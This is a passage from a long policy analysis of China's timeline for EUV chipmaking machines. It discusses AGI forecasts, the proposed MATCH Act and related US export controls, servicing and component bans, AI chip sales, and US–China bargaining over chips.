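The early scenario depends heavily on the assumption that everything else keeps up. In 2035 alone, China's EUV fleet would make processors equivalent to about 60 million H100s. Those processors would need about 20 times as much memory as Chinese makers are expected to supply in 2028, even if they did three times as much arithmetic per gigabyte. If memory production grew only tenfold from 2028 to 2035, half of the 2035 EUV output would be useless for AI.

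### If very capable AI comes first

These shares will matter less if AI transforms the economy or military power before Chinese EUV has any effect. Some of the people building AI expect this to happen. In October 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis reportedly expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. In November, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 percent chance that "Minimal AGI", a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, would arrive before 2028. His definition sets a lower bar than Hassabis's.

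An outside panel gives much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their median forecasts, assuming this happens this century, were 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

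As with EUV, some of this disagreement comes from the wording. An AI that can do what a typical person can is far less capable than one that beats top professionals in every desk job. Hassabis and Legg also run a company that benefits from the belief that AGI is near, though they know more than outsiders about unreleased models.

Whether very capable AI or Chinese EUV volume production comes first depends on which of these forecasts is right. If Hassabis is right, very capable AI comes first in almost every case. If it arrives at the beginning of 2035, the volume production estimates imply a 20 to 36 percent chance that Chinese production has already started, if the middle scenario's probability is spread evenly over its five years. If it arrives in 2047, Chinese EUV probably comes first and has had time to produce a large fleet.

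Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has given another reason to doubt that the date matters. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. About 32,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed could do 10²⁶ operations in three months. Chinese companies have access to well over a hundred times as many H100s, so a shortage of chips would not stop one of them from training such a model if it knew how.

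But training the final model is only one use of computing power. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably because researchers need to test many ideas to find the few that work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and half for running its products. Better algorithms help both countries once they spread, but chips do not spread in the same way. If both countries have the same model and algorithms, each can run the model in proportion to its chips. If AI systems can do the work of engineers, analysts or researchers, the percentages in the table become the relative sizes of the two countries' AI workforces. In 2035, with slower US growth, China would have one AI worker for every eight in the United States with an early start on EUV, and one for every 21 without EUV.

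The date could therefore matter most after very capable AI exists. Suppose an American company builds it in 2029 and a Chinese company matches the model a year and a half later. America's advantage would then rest largely on having more chips, and the table shows how long it might last. With slower US growth, the advantage would begin to shrink in the early 2030s if China started volume production in 2031, and in the second half of the decade if it started in 2034. Neither date would matter if the United States needed only a year or two of advantage, for example to secure its computer systems, but both would matter if it needed ten years.

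The two dates also affect each other. An AI system that can do an engineer's work could help China build its machines, although physical trials would limit the gain. The United States would have more of these systems and could use them to design better chips and expand its own supply. That would move its growth towards the rate in the faster column, or beyond it, just as Chinese EUV was arriving.

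## Whether tighter controls on tools delay Chinese EUV or hasten it

The estimates so far assume that export controls stay roughly as they are. Congress may soon tighten them, and people who know the industry disagree about whether that would delay Chinese EUV or hasten it. The sponsors of the MATCH Act expect tighter controls to hold China back for years, while ASML expects them to speed up its Chinese rivals. Both sides rely on several premises, some with much better evidence than others.

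One argument is that tighter controls delay Chinese EUV by limiting the foreign help a Chinese toolmaker can get, if China cannot find replacements quickly. The toolmaker needs foreign parts it cannot make, such as precise lenses, and finished foreign machines to take apart and study. It also needs advanced fabs in which to find its own machine's faults, and those fabs depend on foreign engineers to keep their other equipment running.

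Tighter controls could hasten Chinese EUV by giving Chinese toolmakers buyers they would not otherwise have, because a fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its wafers on a Chinese scanner. A ban could also give Beijing a reason to spend more and move faster, and Western toolmakers would lose Chinese revenue that would have paid for research.

The last of these premises concerns only ASML's lead. If ASML's research slowed, China would have less catching up to do, but its own machine would be ready no sooner. ASML's loss of sales may also be modest. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* quotes ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, telling analysts in 2024 that ASML bases its forecasts on world demand for wafers, wherever fabs make them. If China cannot buy a machine, a fab elsewhere often will. That is less likely with machines for older chips, because many companies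 outside China are wary of investing in making those chips.

The ban on EUV machines has left Chinese fabs with no prospect of importing one since 2019, so further controls cannot make them more dependent on a domestic supplier. New controls can still affect the supply of parts and people, the condition of the fabs, and the demand for Chinese DUV machines, whose engineers may later work on EUV.

### What followed the earlier controls

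China already had plans to build EUV machines when the current era of controls began in 2018. An official roadmap from September 2015, cited by CSIS, called for domestic immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. Beijing's reported goal of first working chips by 2028 fits that timetable, so the controls do not seem to have changed the official deadline much.

But the roadmap did not secure customers for Chinese toolmakers. It called for Chinese companies to supply half of the country's 90 nm lithography machines before 2020, and SMEE has sold almost none. Attitudes changed after April 2018, when Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE from American chips. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began to remove American technology from its supply chain. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full-time. No significant US control applied to YMTC at the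 time, but fear of future controls was enough to prompt the effort. That fear would probably persist even if Congress left the rules alone.

Chinese toolmakers have since gained a larger share of their home market, though estimates of that share differ. Hindustan Times reports the Bernstein figures for 2021 and 2026, and CSIS reports the two estimates for 2023.

| Year | Chinese suppliers' share of tool purchases in China | Estimate by |
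|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Under 10% | Bernstein |
| 2023 | 9.6% | CSIS |
| Around 2023 | 15% | Bernstein |
| 2025 | 35% (lithography: 18%) | China's semiconductor industry association |
| 2026 | Over 25% | Bernstein |

Bernstein's figures rise by roughly three percentage points a year, with no obvious jump after the US controls of October 2022. Three figures are too few to rule one out, however.

Stockpiling distorts these shares. China took 70 percent of the immersion DUV machines ASML sold in 2024, up from 26 percent in 2022, according to a congressional committee's findings reported in AFP's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military-linked companies* (2025). CSIS infers from toolmakers' comments in July 2024 that many imported tools had not yet been installed. In an invented example, if Chinese toolmakers sell $6 billion of equipment at home and foreign toolmakers sell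 $34 billion there, the Chinese share is 15 percent. If foreign sales then fall to $20 billion because buyers have stockpiled enough, and Chinese sales stay the same, the Chinese share rises to 23 percent.

Lithography has faced some of the strictest controls, yet the Chinese share of that market is only about half the Chinese share for all tools. CSIS also points out that China made its fastest progress in solar cells and electric vehicles, where the United States applied no export controls. It cites a 2024 Bernstein review that found that technical and market complexity best predicted Chinese progress. This is reasonable evidence against the view that controls are the main cause of Chinese success, but it doesn't show what happens when Chinese fabs have to buy lithography machines from domestic suppliers. Most have never had to, because they could go on buying many of ASML's DUV machines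 throughout.

Aishengna is the best evidence that tighter controls hasten China's progress. Its state-owned shareholders founded it in August 2023, a month before the Netherlands began to require licences for the more advanced immersion machines, and it started production about three years later. SMEE had been working on lithography since 2002 without getting that far. But the 2015 roadmap set a target of a domestic immersion machine before 2025, so China was behind its own plan even with the controls.

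CSIS offers an explanation for both halves of this record. The controls of 2018 to 2020 made Beijing and Chinese fabs want domestic tools more, but left toolmakers free to hire American experts and buy American parts. The controls of 2022 and 2023 restricted that help when Beijing and the fabs already wanted domestic tools about as much as they could. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew quickly throughout, but somewhat more slowly after 2021. CSIS calls this interpretation plausible but not proven. Its figures leave out SMEE and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, the companies most involved in EUV.

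CSIS argues by analogy that if the United States sold China nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own. The analogy fits the Chinese government's intentions but not the fabs' choices. A navy belongs to the state, which wants independence, whereas a fab manager has to choose between a proven foreign machine and a riskier domestic one. Chinese fabs were still reluctant to try domestic tools in May 2026, so their demand for those tools, unlike Beijing's, could still grow.

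Early controls probably hastened Chinese toolmaking, while later controls on parts and expertise probably slowed it. The effect of a new control depends on which of these it resembles.

### What the MATCH Act contains

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, resembles both. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two main mechanisms. The first would ban sales of certain tools to anyone in China. An early amendment removed one type of etching tool from this list, leaving immersion DUV machines as the main target. The second would restrict access to almost all supplies and services for five companies and their affiliates: SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

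The U.S. House committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) covers components as well as whole machines and adds the factories of Chinese toolmakers. It exempts existing foreign-owned fabs in China.

The bill first requires US officials to try to persuade allies to adopt the same controls. If that fails, the Commerce Department must extend American jurisdiction to foreign machines that rely on American technology. Under the House text, any amount of controlled American content would bring a machine under US jurisdiction. In 2018 the threshold was 25 percent, and ASML's EUV machine fell below it.

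The original bill gave allies 150 days before the US would impose controls unilaterally. The Senate version keeps that deadline but allows an extension of up to 90 days. The House committee's version allows 240 days, with a possible extension of 60. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, unilateral controls would begin between late May and late October 2027, which would give Chinese fabs at least five months to stockpile tools.

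The House version of the MATCH Act expires after five years, although ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the controls as nearly permanent. If a law with that clause were signed in December 2026, it would lapse in December 2031, when the early scenario ends. Congress would have to renew it for it to apply in most of the years when Chinese EUV production is likely to begin.

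### The bill in early December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 in April, and its sponsors later sought to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for more than half a century. A security scandal at Nvidia then revived interest in several stalled bills on chip exports. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the required lawmakers to approve the attachment. Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks* reports that the White House has signalled support for some of the measures, including tighter rules for Dutch and Japanese toolmakers.

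As of 5 December, the MATCH Act was likely to become law, but Congress still had to pass the defence package. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December.

The negotiators had softened one important provision. Earlier versions would have stopped ASML's engineers from maintaining restricted machines in China, but Eastland reports that companies would now need an American licence to do so. How much difference this makes depends on how the Commerce Department treats applications, since refusing all of them would amount to a ban. The Senate bill had come with a policy of denying applications, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*.

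### The case for the bill and the objections

House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast argues in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these tools China cannot make its own chips and probably won't be able to "for years to come". This goes too far, since Chinese fabs already own hundreds of DUV machines and the bill would not remove them. The sponsors' argument about diversion is stronger. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) explains that rules aimed at individual fabs do not stop a company from buying equipment for an older fab and later moving it to an advanced one. Applying the rules to the whole company does prevent this.

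Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says the existing controls have slowed China, but that allied tools, parts and servicing still reach its advanced fabs. In testimony to Congress, he called for the Netherlands and Japan to match the American rules (McGuire 2025). The current rules have also been called unfair, because American toolmakers may not service equipment in those fabs while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may.

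John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, thinks Beijing will use ASML's machines to build an industry that eventually pushes ASML out of the market. He and Dassen both think ASML faces Chinese competition, but they disagree about whether selling to China or refusing to sell brings it sooner. ASML has a clear financial interest in selling. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales could be at risk, far more than the $1 billion to $1.5 billion in service revenue that people usually mention.

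The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington deciding for it. Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and said existing rules and agreements make it unnecessary, according to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*. The Dutch cabinet wrote to Congress on 4 December. The same day, trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma confirmed that the softer terms on servicing had not changed the Dutch position and that the government would consider how to resist the law if it passed, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*. EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič also wants allies to agree on controls rather than have them imposed, according to Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*.

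These objections offer little evidence about whether the controls would work, but they do affect how effective the controls would be, because American officials need Dutch help to enforce rules on a Dutch company. ASML could also break Chinese law by complying. IO+ reports that China adopted decrees this year that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

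Japan has required licences for 23 categories of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, according to TrendForce. Tokyo Electron earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does, so the bill would cost it a lot. Chinese companies could also replace its etching and deposition tools more easily than ASML's scanners. A Japanese executive quoted by CSIS planned to build separate supply chains for the American and Chinese blocs, which would protect that executive's company's sales but weaken the controls.

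*Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, by Amuse on X, raises a different objection, that Congress would limit the president's discretion. In September 2024 the Dutch took over from Washington the licensing of two ASML immersion machines, so allies can adopt US controls without a statutory deadline. But this example also supports the bill's sponsors, because the Dutch acted after the United States had imposed its own licences on those machines.

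### DUV output within months

A ban on sales would affect China's output slowly, because fabs would keep the scanners they have, including any still in storage. Cutting off servicing could reduce output much sooner. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate tools and replace parts. The House text defines servicing broadly enough to include remote diagnosis, software updates and training.

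Some experts think the affected tools would stop working within a year. ChinaTalk doubts this, because most of the engineers who maintain them in China are Chinese and would stay when their employers left. Spare parts would be harder to get. Lasers for DUV machines wear out, and it is unclear whether Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton could still supply new ones. RSLaser, a Beijing company, might provide substitutes, unauthorised dealers sell copies of many parts, and Chinese fabs have built up stocks. A gradual loss of output therefore seems more likely than a sudden halt.

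Even a gradual loss of output could exceed what Chinese toolmakers can replace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the covered fabs have 170 DUV machines and that poorer servicing cuts their uptime from 90 to 70 percent. The fabs would lose as much output as if they had lost 38 machines (170 × 0.2 ÷ 0.9), almost twice the number Aishengna plans to build in 2027.

The bill may hurt Chinese AI chip production more by restricting CXMT than by restricting SMIC, because Huawei's main shortage is of memory, and memory makers also use immersion DUV. If CXMT cannot add scanners or keep its existing ones running, that shortage will last longer.

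Tighter controls would also hurt carmakers and consumer electronics companies, because Chinese fabs use the same machines to make older chips for their products. These companies couldn't tell whether Washington meant to hurt them, and they would add to the pressure to relax the rules.

### EUV development over years

Changes to DUV servicing in 2027 would not soon affect China's EUV timeline. In the middle and late scenarios, volume production begins at least five years from now. A Chinese EUV fab will need immersion machines for most of its layers, but by then Aishengna may be able to supply them. Reuters noted in July that Aishengna's scanners would give Chinese fabs an alternative if Western governments restricted servicing, although they were still far from matching ASML's.

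A servicing ban could delay Chinese EUV, probably mainly by damaging SMIC, the most likely place to test an EUV machine. SMIC's low yields and idle equipment already make a new scanner's faults harder to find. Worse servicing would lower yields further and idle more equipment, which would matter more if the damage lasted.

A ban on servicing ASML's machines in China could instead hasten Chinese EUV. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran cited by Hindustan Times, warns that machines ASML can no longer service would probably pass to Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and extract their data. Chinese engineers have already dismantled older ASML equipment for the Shenzhen prototype, but a ban would leave fabs with less to lose by giving up more machines. A fab that gives up a scanner ASML keeps running loses valuable production, but a broken scanner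 that nobody may repair is worth more as a source of parts and designs.

This warning is convincing for DUV. A group that inherited dozens of machines and the people who maintain them could probably save several years of work on its own scanner. What it learned about wafer stages, alignment and control software would carry over to EUV, but most of what it learned about optics and light sources would not. ASML's engineers in China also have no EUV machines to work on there.

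The parts that carry over may not be the ones that decide the date. Suppose, again with invented dates, that China's wafer stage would be ready in 2031 and its mirrors in 2036. The mirrors would still determine the machine's date if China finished the stage two years early or if a control delayed it by two years. Extra money and urgency bring the machine forward only if they speed up the slowest part, which at present seems to be the optics.

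A servicing ban could therefore cut Chinese chip output in 2027 and 2028 but barely change the EUV date. It could bring the date forward if Aishengna learned more from the unserviced machines than SMIC lost by running worse ones, or push it back if the loss were greater. It is too hard to predict which effect would be larger, so the ban is no reason to revise the scenario probabilities in either direction.

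### Controls on components

Controlling components is a more direct way to delay Chinese EUV. The Japanese supply delays that held back Aishengna this year are the clearest public evidence that a Chinese lithography company still depends on foreign parts. The House version of the MATCH Act would treat the factories of all Chinese toolmakers like advanced fabs, so suppliers would need licences to sell to them, which officials would normally refuse. The bill covers goods with any controlled American content and many others containing chips designed or made with American technology, which could include most of the electronics in a scanner. It also directs officials to consider components such as optics and lasers.

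If this provision survives in the final law, it matters more for EUV than the rules on servicing. It would not stop the Shenzhen team from finishing one machine, because a laboratory can find a few lenses or sensors on the second-hand market. But a company that wants to build 50 machines a year needs reliable deliveries of identical parts, which smugglers are bad at providing. Component controls would do little to prevent first working chips in 2028 or 2030, but they could delay volume production and slow the growth of the fleet afterwards.

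Controls on parts could also hasten China's development of its own parts. A Chinese scanner maker that cannot buy Japanese parts has to buy Chinese ones, and Huawei is already investing in optics and light-source companies. Replacing simple parts might take a year or two. The most precise optics would take much longer, and China needs to develop EUV mirrors itself whatever Congress does.

Some of the gaps are in Europe. UA.News' *Премьер Нидерландов раскритиковал MATCH Act США*, citing Politico, reports that the new rules could also cover ZEISS and TRUMPF. ZEISS says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so a formal ban would change little for ZEISS. Resale inside China is a bigger gap. The House text covers transfers within the country, but American officials cannot inspect a Chinese auction house, and the sellers may have no foreign business to lose.

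### Controls on recruitment

Governments could also make it harder for China to hire the kind of engineers who built the Shenzhen prototype. The United States already restricts Americans' work for advanced Chinese fabs. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese customers responded by asking toolmakers to remove US citizens from their supply chains. The rule evidently limited Americans' involvement, but most of the people China needs are in the Netherlands and Germany.

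The Dutch and German governments could adopt a similar rule for anyone who has worked on EUV. It would deter people who want to keep a European passport, pension or home, but would do less to deter the Chinese-born retirees in Shenzhen, who may not plan to return. Enforcement would also come late. By the time the Dutch newspaper *NRC* reported in 2023 that a former ASML employee who had stolen secrets was working for Huawei, the knowledge had already left ASML.

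Employers could instead pay their most important specialists to stay, or keep them on retainer after they retire. Matching China's $700,000 signing bonuses for 100 people would cost $70 million, less than 1 percent of the annual sales ASML could lose under the MATCH Act. The mirror makers at ZEISS are the best place to start. Retention pay can't undo the fact that former ASML staff have already taught engineers in Shenzhen a good deal.

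A ban on servicing would work against all of this, since it would leave ASML's engineers in China without their main work and make them easier for Chinese lithography companies to hire. The engineers know DUV better than EUV, but those companies need people who can diagnose a faulty machine in a working fab, and China has few of them outside ASML. ASML could limit the losses by keeping these engineers employed, which would be much easier if the Commerce Department granted some servicing licences.

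## Choosing US policy for an early, a middle and a late date

Tighter controls on tools might bring China's EUV date forward or push it back, so Washington has to choose its policies without knowing the date. In all three scenarios, until about 2030, Chinese fabs rely on immersion DUV, Huawei is short of memory, and Chinese EUV machines add almost nothing to the country's stock of AI chips. A policy that brings its benefits by then is therefore worth about the same in all three. The date matters more for policies that bring their benefits later, such as controls meant to last through the 2030s or money for a new kind of lithography.

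### Who wants what

Both parties in Congress favour tight controls. Besides the MATCH Act, the annual defence bill is likely to include two bills on chips. The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling China chips as good as Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, Eastland reports. The Chip Security Act would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to be trackable. The House version of the AI Overwatch Act, as introduced, would also give Congress 30 days to block certain export licences, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. A House committee approved that act by 42 votes to 2. Support is unlikely to weaken when Democrats take over the Senate in January, because Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, backs all three bills.

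The administration is divided. President Trump suggested in November that the United States could let China buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. If Trump signed the AI Overwatch Act this month, its 18-month ban could end in mid-2028, before the earliest date he mentioned. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has complained that the Commerce Department is too slow to restrict some Nvidia exports. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that controls on chipmaking tools were crucial to keeping America's lead, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026).

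Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants to sell to China within limits the government sets. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Both have a commercial interest, because Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

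Several Washington think tanks worry more about older lithography machines than about EUV. The Center for a New American Security argued in *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) that the Shenzhen prototype would not be commercially viable before 2030 and that the real threat was China's easy access to older equipment. Fedasiuk and Torres make a similar case in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, and also want to stop China from upgrading the machines it has.

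Beijing opposes all of this. It denounced the three bills in July as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. After Washington restricted rented chips in November, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

### What selling AI chips changes

Until January 2026, the Commerce Department presumed that it would refuse applications to sell advanced AI chips to China. It now decides case by case for the H200, AMD's similar MI325X and weaker chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets several conditions:

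- Sales to China may not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from American customers.
- China and Macau may receive at most half as many units of a product as customers in the United States have received.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips before export.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.

The administration also announced that the US government would take a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. Commerce under secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

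The volume cap is looser than it sounds, because if American customers have received 4 million H200s, Chinese customers can receive 2 million, a third of the combined total. The cap protects America's lead mainly because American customers also get newer chips, which Chinese customers cannot buy under the rule.

Companies asked to sell China 3.4 million chips, and the department approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Since an H200 is about as fast as an H100, the approved chips would have matched Huawei's entire expected output for 2026. The approvals cover December 2025 to May 2026 and include 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The Pentagon lists both companies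 as allegedly having military backing.

Few of these chips seem to have reached China. Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s there. China was partly responsible. Nvidia said in an August filing that Beijing had restricted the sales, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had already said in January that China was "rejecting" the chip, according to Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. A US policy of selling chips to China therefore also depends on Beijing's cooperation.

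If the sales did go ahead, the chips would matter more to China now than in 2030. Chinese companies now have access to about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, or 14 percent of America's stock. Adding all 3.4 million chips that companies applied to sell would raise that to 25 percent. But at the growth rates used earlier, China would have 30 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030 and the United States 512 million. The same chips would then raise China's stock only from 5.9 to 6.5 percent of America's.

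The effect of a single sale would therefore mostly fade before Chinese EUV machines mattered, even in the early scenario. Whether to sell H200s in 2027 depends much more on how soon very capable AI arrives than on when China builds those machines. The EUV date matters more for a policy of selling China newer chips every year. Those imports could be one of China's main sources of computing power well into the 2030s in the late scenario, but Chinese chips would start to replace them in the early one.

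### Whether sales keep China dependent

In a statement to lawmakers published by The Business Times, Huang argues that restrictions give Huawei a protected home market where it can grow and develop rival standards (Huang, in *I take full responsibility*). In his view, if American companies can compete in China, Chinese developers will keep using American technology and Washington will keep some influence over them.

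The argument that Nvidia's sales to China reduce Huawei's may be right about the 2030s, but it is a poor reason to sell chips in 2027. Nvidia can take sales from Huawei only if Huawei has more chips than its customers want, and at present Huawei cannot make enough even for Chinese customers. An H200 sold to Alibaba therefore adds to China's computing power and takes little or no business from Huawei. That could change once EUV production and better memory let Huawei produce a surplus.

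Software is a better reason, because Huawei's needs more users to catch up with Nvidia's, and a Chinese company that can buy H200s has less need to switch to Huawei. But Washington has banned one Nvidia product after another, so a sensible Chinese company would prepare for the next ban even while buying H200s. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 also suggest that it will not let Chinese companies become very dependent on Nvidia.

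Chip sales would be even less likely to slow China's EUV programme. China's official policy was to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment even before the American controls of 2018, as CSIS notes. The state pays for the Shenzhen project, so lower sales at Huawei might reduce what the company can spend on lithography, but not what the government can spend.

### Denying tools and protecting secrets

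In congressional testimony, McGuire called tool controls the United States' "single most decisive leverage point" in its technology competition with China, because the tools are so hard for China to make. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wants to extend these controls to all of China. Its *Selling the Forges of the Future* calls for restrictions on every tool that can process 300 mm wafers, the standard size for modern chips, and on related parts and consumables.

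Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that China's existing DUV machines can almost certainly print millions of advanced processor dies in 2026. That is plausible, since Huawei's planned 1.5 million Ascend chips need about 3 million dies. But many more dies would be of little use without memory to go with them, so for now the controls on CXMT may matter more than those on SMIC.

Denying China chipmaking tools is more useful the later its EUV production starts. If production starts in 2031, DUV controls limit China's best chips for about four years, counting from 2027. If it starts in 2039, the controls limit them for 12 years, unless Aishengna replaces ASML's immersion machines first, which it probably will by the mid-2030s. In the late scenario, controls on sales of DUV machines may therefore lose their effect years before the EUV ban does, while controls on optics and measuring equipment last longer.

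Protecting ASML and its suppliers from theft is useful in every scenario. In a late scenario, it helps delay China's first working machines. In an early one, China already knows enough to build working machines but still has to make them fast and reliable, and their speed and reliability can matter more than several years of delay. Maintenance records and control software that help China raise uptime are therefore worth guarding as closely as mirror designs.

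AI Futures Project expects a determined, state-backed hacking effort to overcome ASML's internal monitoring and access controls. Allied intelligence agencies could help protect ASML and especially its smaller suppliers, which have fewer security staff. This would cost little compared with losing sales in China.

### Paying for the next lithography and more capacity

If China gets standard EUV machines, the United States could still keep a lead by moving to better ones. The nearest option is High-NA EUV, ASML's newest type, which has a numerical aperture of 0.55 instead of 0.33. With the same k₁ of 0.32, it prints features of about 8 nm instead of 13 nm (0.32 × 13.5 nm ÷ 0.55). ASML already sells these machines, so public money would mainly help chipmakers adopt them sooner.

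The American company xLight is developing a different EUV light source, which would use a particle accelerator and free-electron lasers to make the light, then pipe it to ASML's scanners in the fab. By the throughput formula given earlier, doubling the source's power from 1,000 to 2,000 watts would raise output by only 17 percent at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, and by 29 percent at 60. xLight's source would therefore be most useful for the most advanced chips, whose finest features need higher doses.

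Another American company, Substrate, is trying to build X-ray lithography machines that would compete with ASML's. AI Futures Project calls this more speculative. It also says Tsinghua University's accelerator project has reportedly received money for a test site in Xiongan, near Beijing. It advises heavy scepticism about all these alternatives, which seems right, since IBM and NTT both gave up on X-ray lithography.

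EUV took 22 years to go from the start of commercial development to its first use in production. Even if a new method took only ten, funding it in 2027 would make it ready in 2037, too late to prepare for an early Chinese start. If Washington waited until China reached volume production in 2034, the method would be ready in 2044. Washington therefore has to fund research before it knows the date, and spending a little on several methods is easier to justify than spending a lot on X-rays.

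More chips and power plants would help sooner. On 3 December Trump signed a law to speed up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects, which officials say could unlock $1.5 trillion of energy investment, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* (2026). If power is the main limit on American AI, as Pilz and colleagues expect, the law could matter more than another chip rule. If the limit is ASML's output, as Dylan Patel expects, money would help more if it went to ASML's suppliers.

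Trump also predicted that the United States would have almost half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of this presidential term. Moving a factory from Taiwan to Arizona makes supply safer but does not increase the number of chips. The balance of computing power depends on total allied output, which could largely offset China getting EUV early. In the earlier calculation, China has 6 percent of America's computing power in 2035 if it gets EUV early and US growth is fast, compared with 5 percent if it never gets EUV and US growth is slow.

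### Bargaining with Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. The first two meetings produced agreements to cut some tariffs, communicate better about AI risks and extend a trade truce until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported the AI agreement in September.

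It is less clear what they agreed about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on safety. Chinese state media describe something weaker. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says the countries should coordinate more to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. Neither account mentions limits on computing power or on training AI models.

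A deal in which the United States relaxed controls in return for a slower Chinese EUV programme would require Beijing to abandon its long-standing goal of making its own tools, and Beijing has shown little interest so far. When Washington offered H200 chips, Beijing restricted purchases.

A Chinese promise to slow down would also be nearly impossible to check. The Shenzhen team hid its prototype for most of a year, and during a pause engineers could keep polishing mirrors in a secret laboratory. The exchange would also favour China, which could restart the programme within weeks, while the United States could not take back chips it had delivered. Washington should assume that relaxing its controls would not delay China's EUV machines.

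An agreement on how both countries use AI is more realistic. Large data centres are harder to hide than laboratories because they show up in satellite images. Inspections would also be easier while China's advanced chips come from a few fabs and limited imports. After several years of EUV production, China could have many more chips that no foreign government had counted. Volume production is therefore a rough deadline for agreeing on a way to count chips. Very capable AI could arrive long before then, so talks on AI safety should not wait for news about lithography.

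Beijing may not want limits on AI while it is behind, because they could lock in its disadvantage, and the United States may not want them while it is ahead. An agreement that covers only the most dangerous uses, such as AI control of nuclear weapons, would avoid most of this problem and give either side less reason to demand relief from export controls in return.

Taiwan also came up in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account, Xi asked the United States to "do the right thing" and Trump said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. China's summary of the meeting did not mention AI chips, so neither leader is known to have linked the two subjects. China already has less access to Taiwan's fabs than it once had, because Huawei lost TSMC as a supplier in 2020. If Trump's forecast about American chip manufacturing came true, the United States would also depend less on Taiwan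 by early 2029, before even the early EUV date. None of this shows that either government considers EUV when it makes decisions about Taiwan, so planners have no good evidence for changing their estimate of the risk of war when the expected EUV date moves.

### If the date is early

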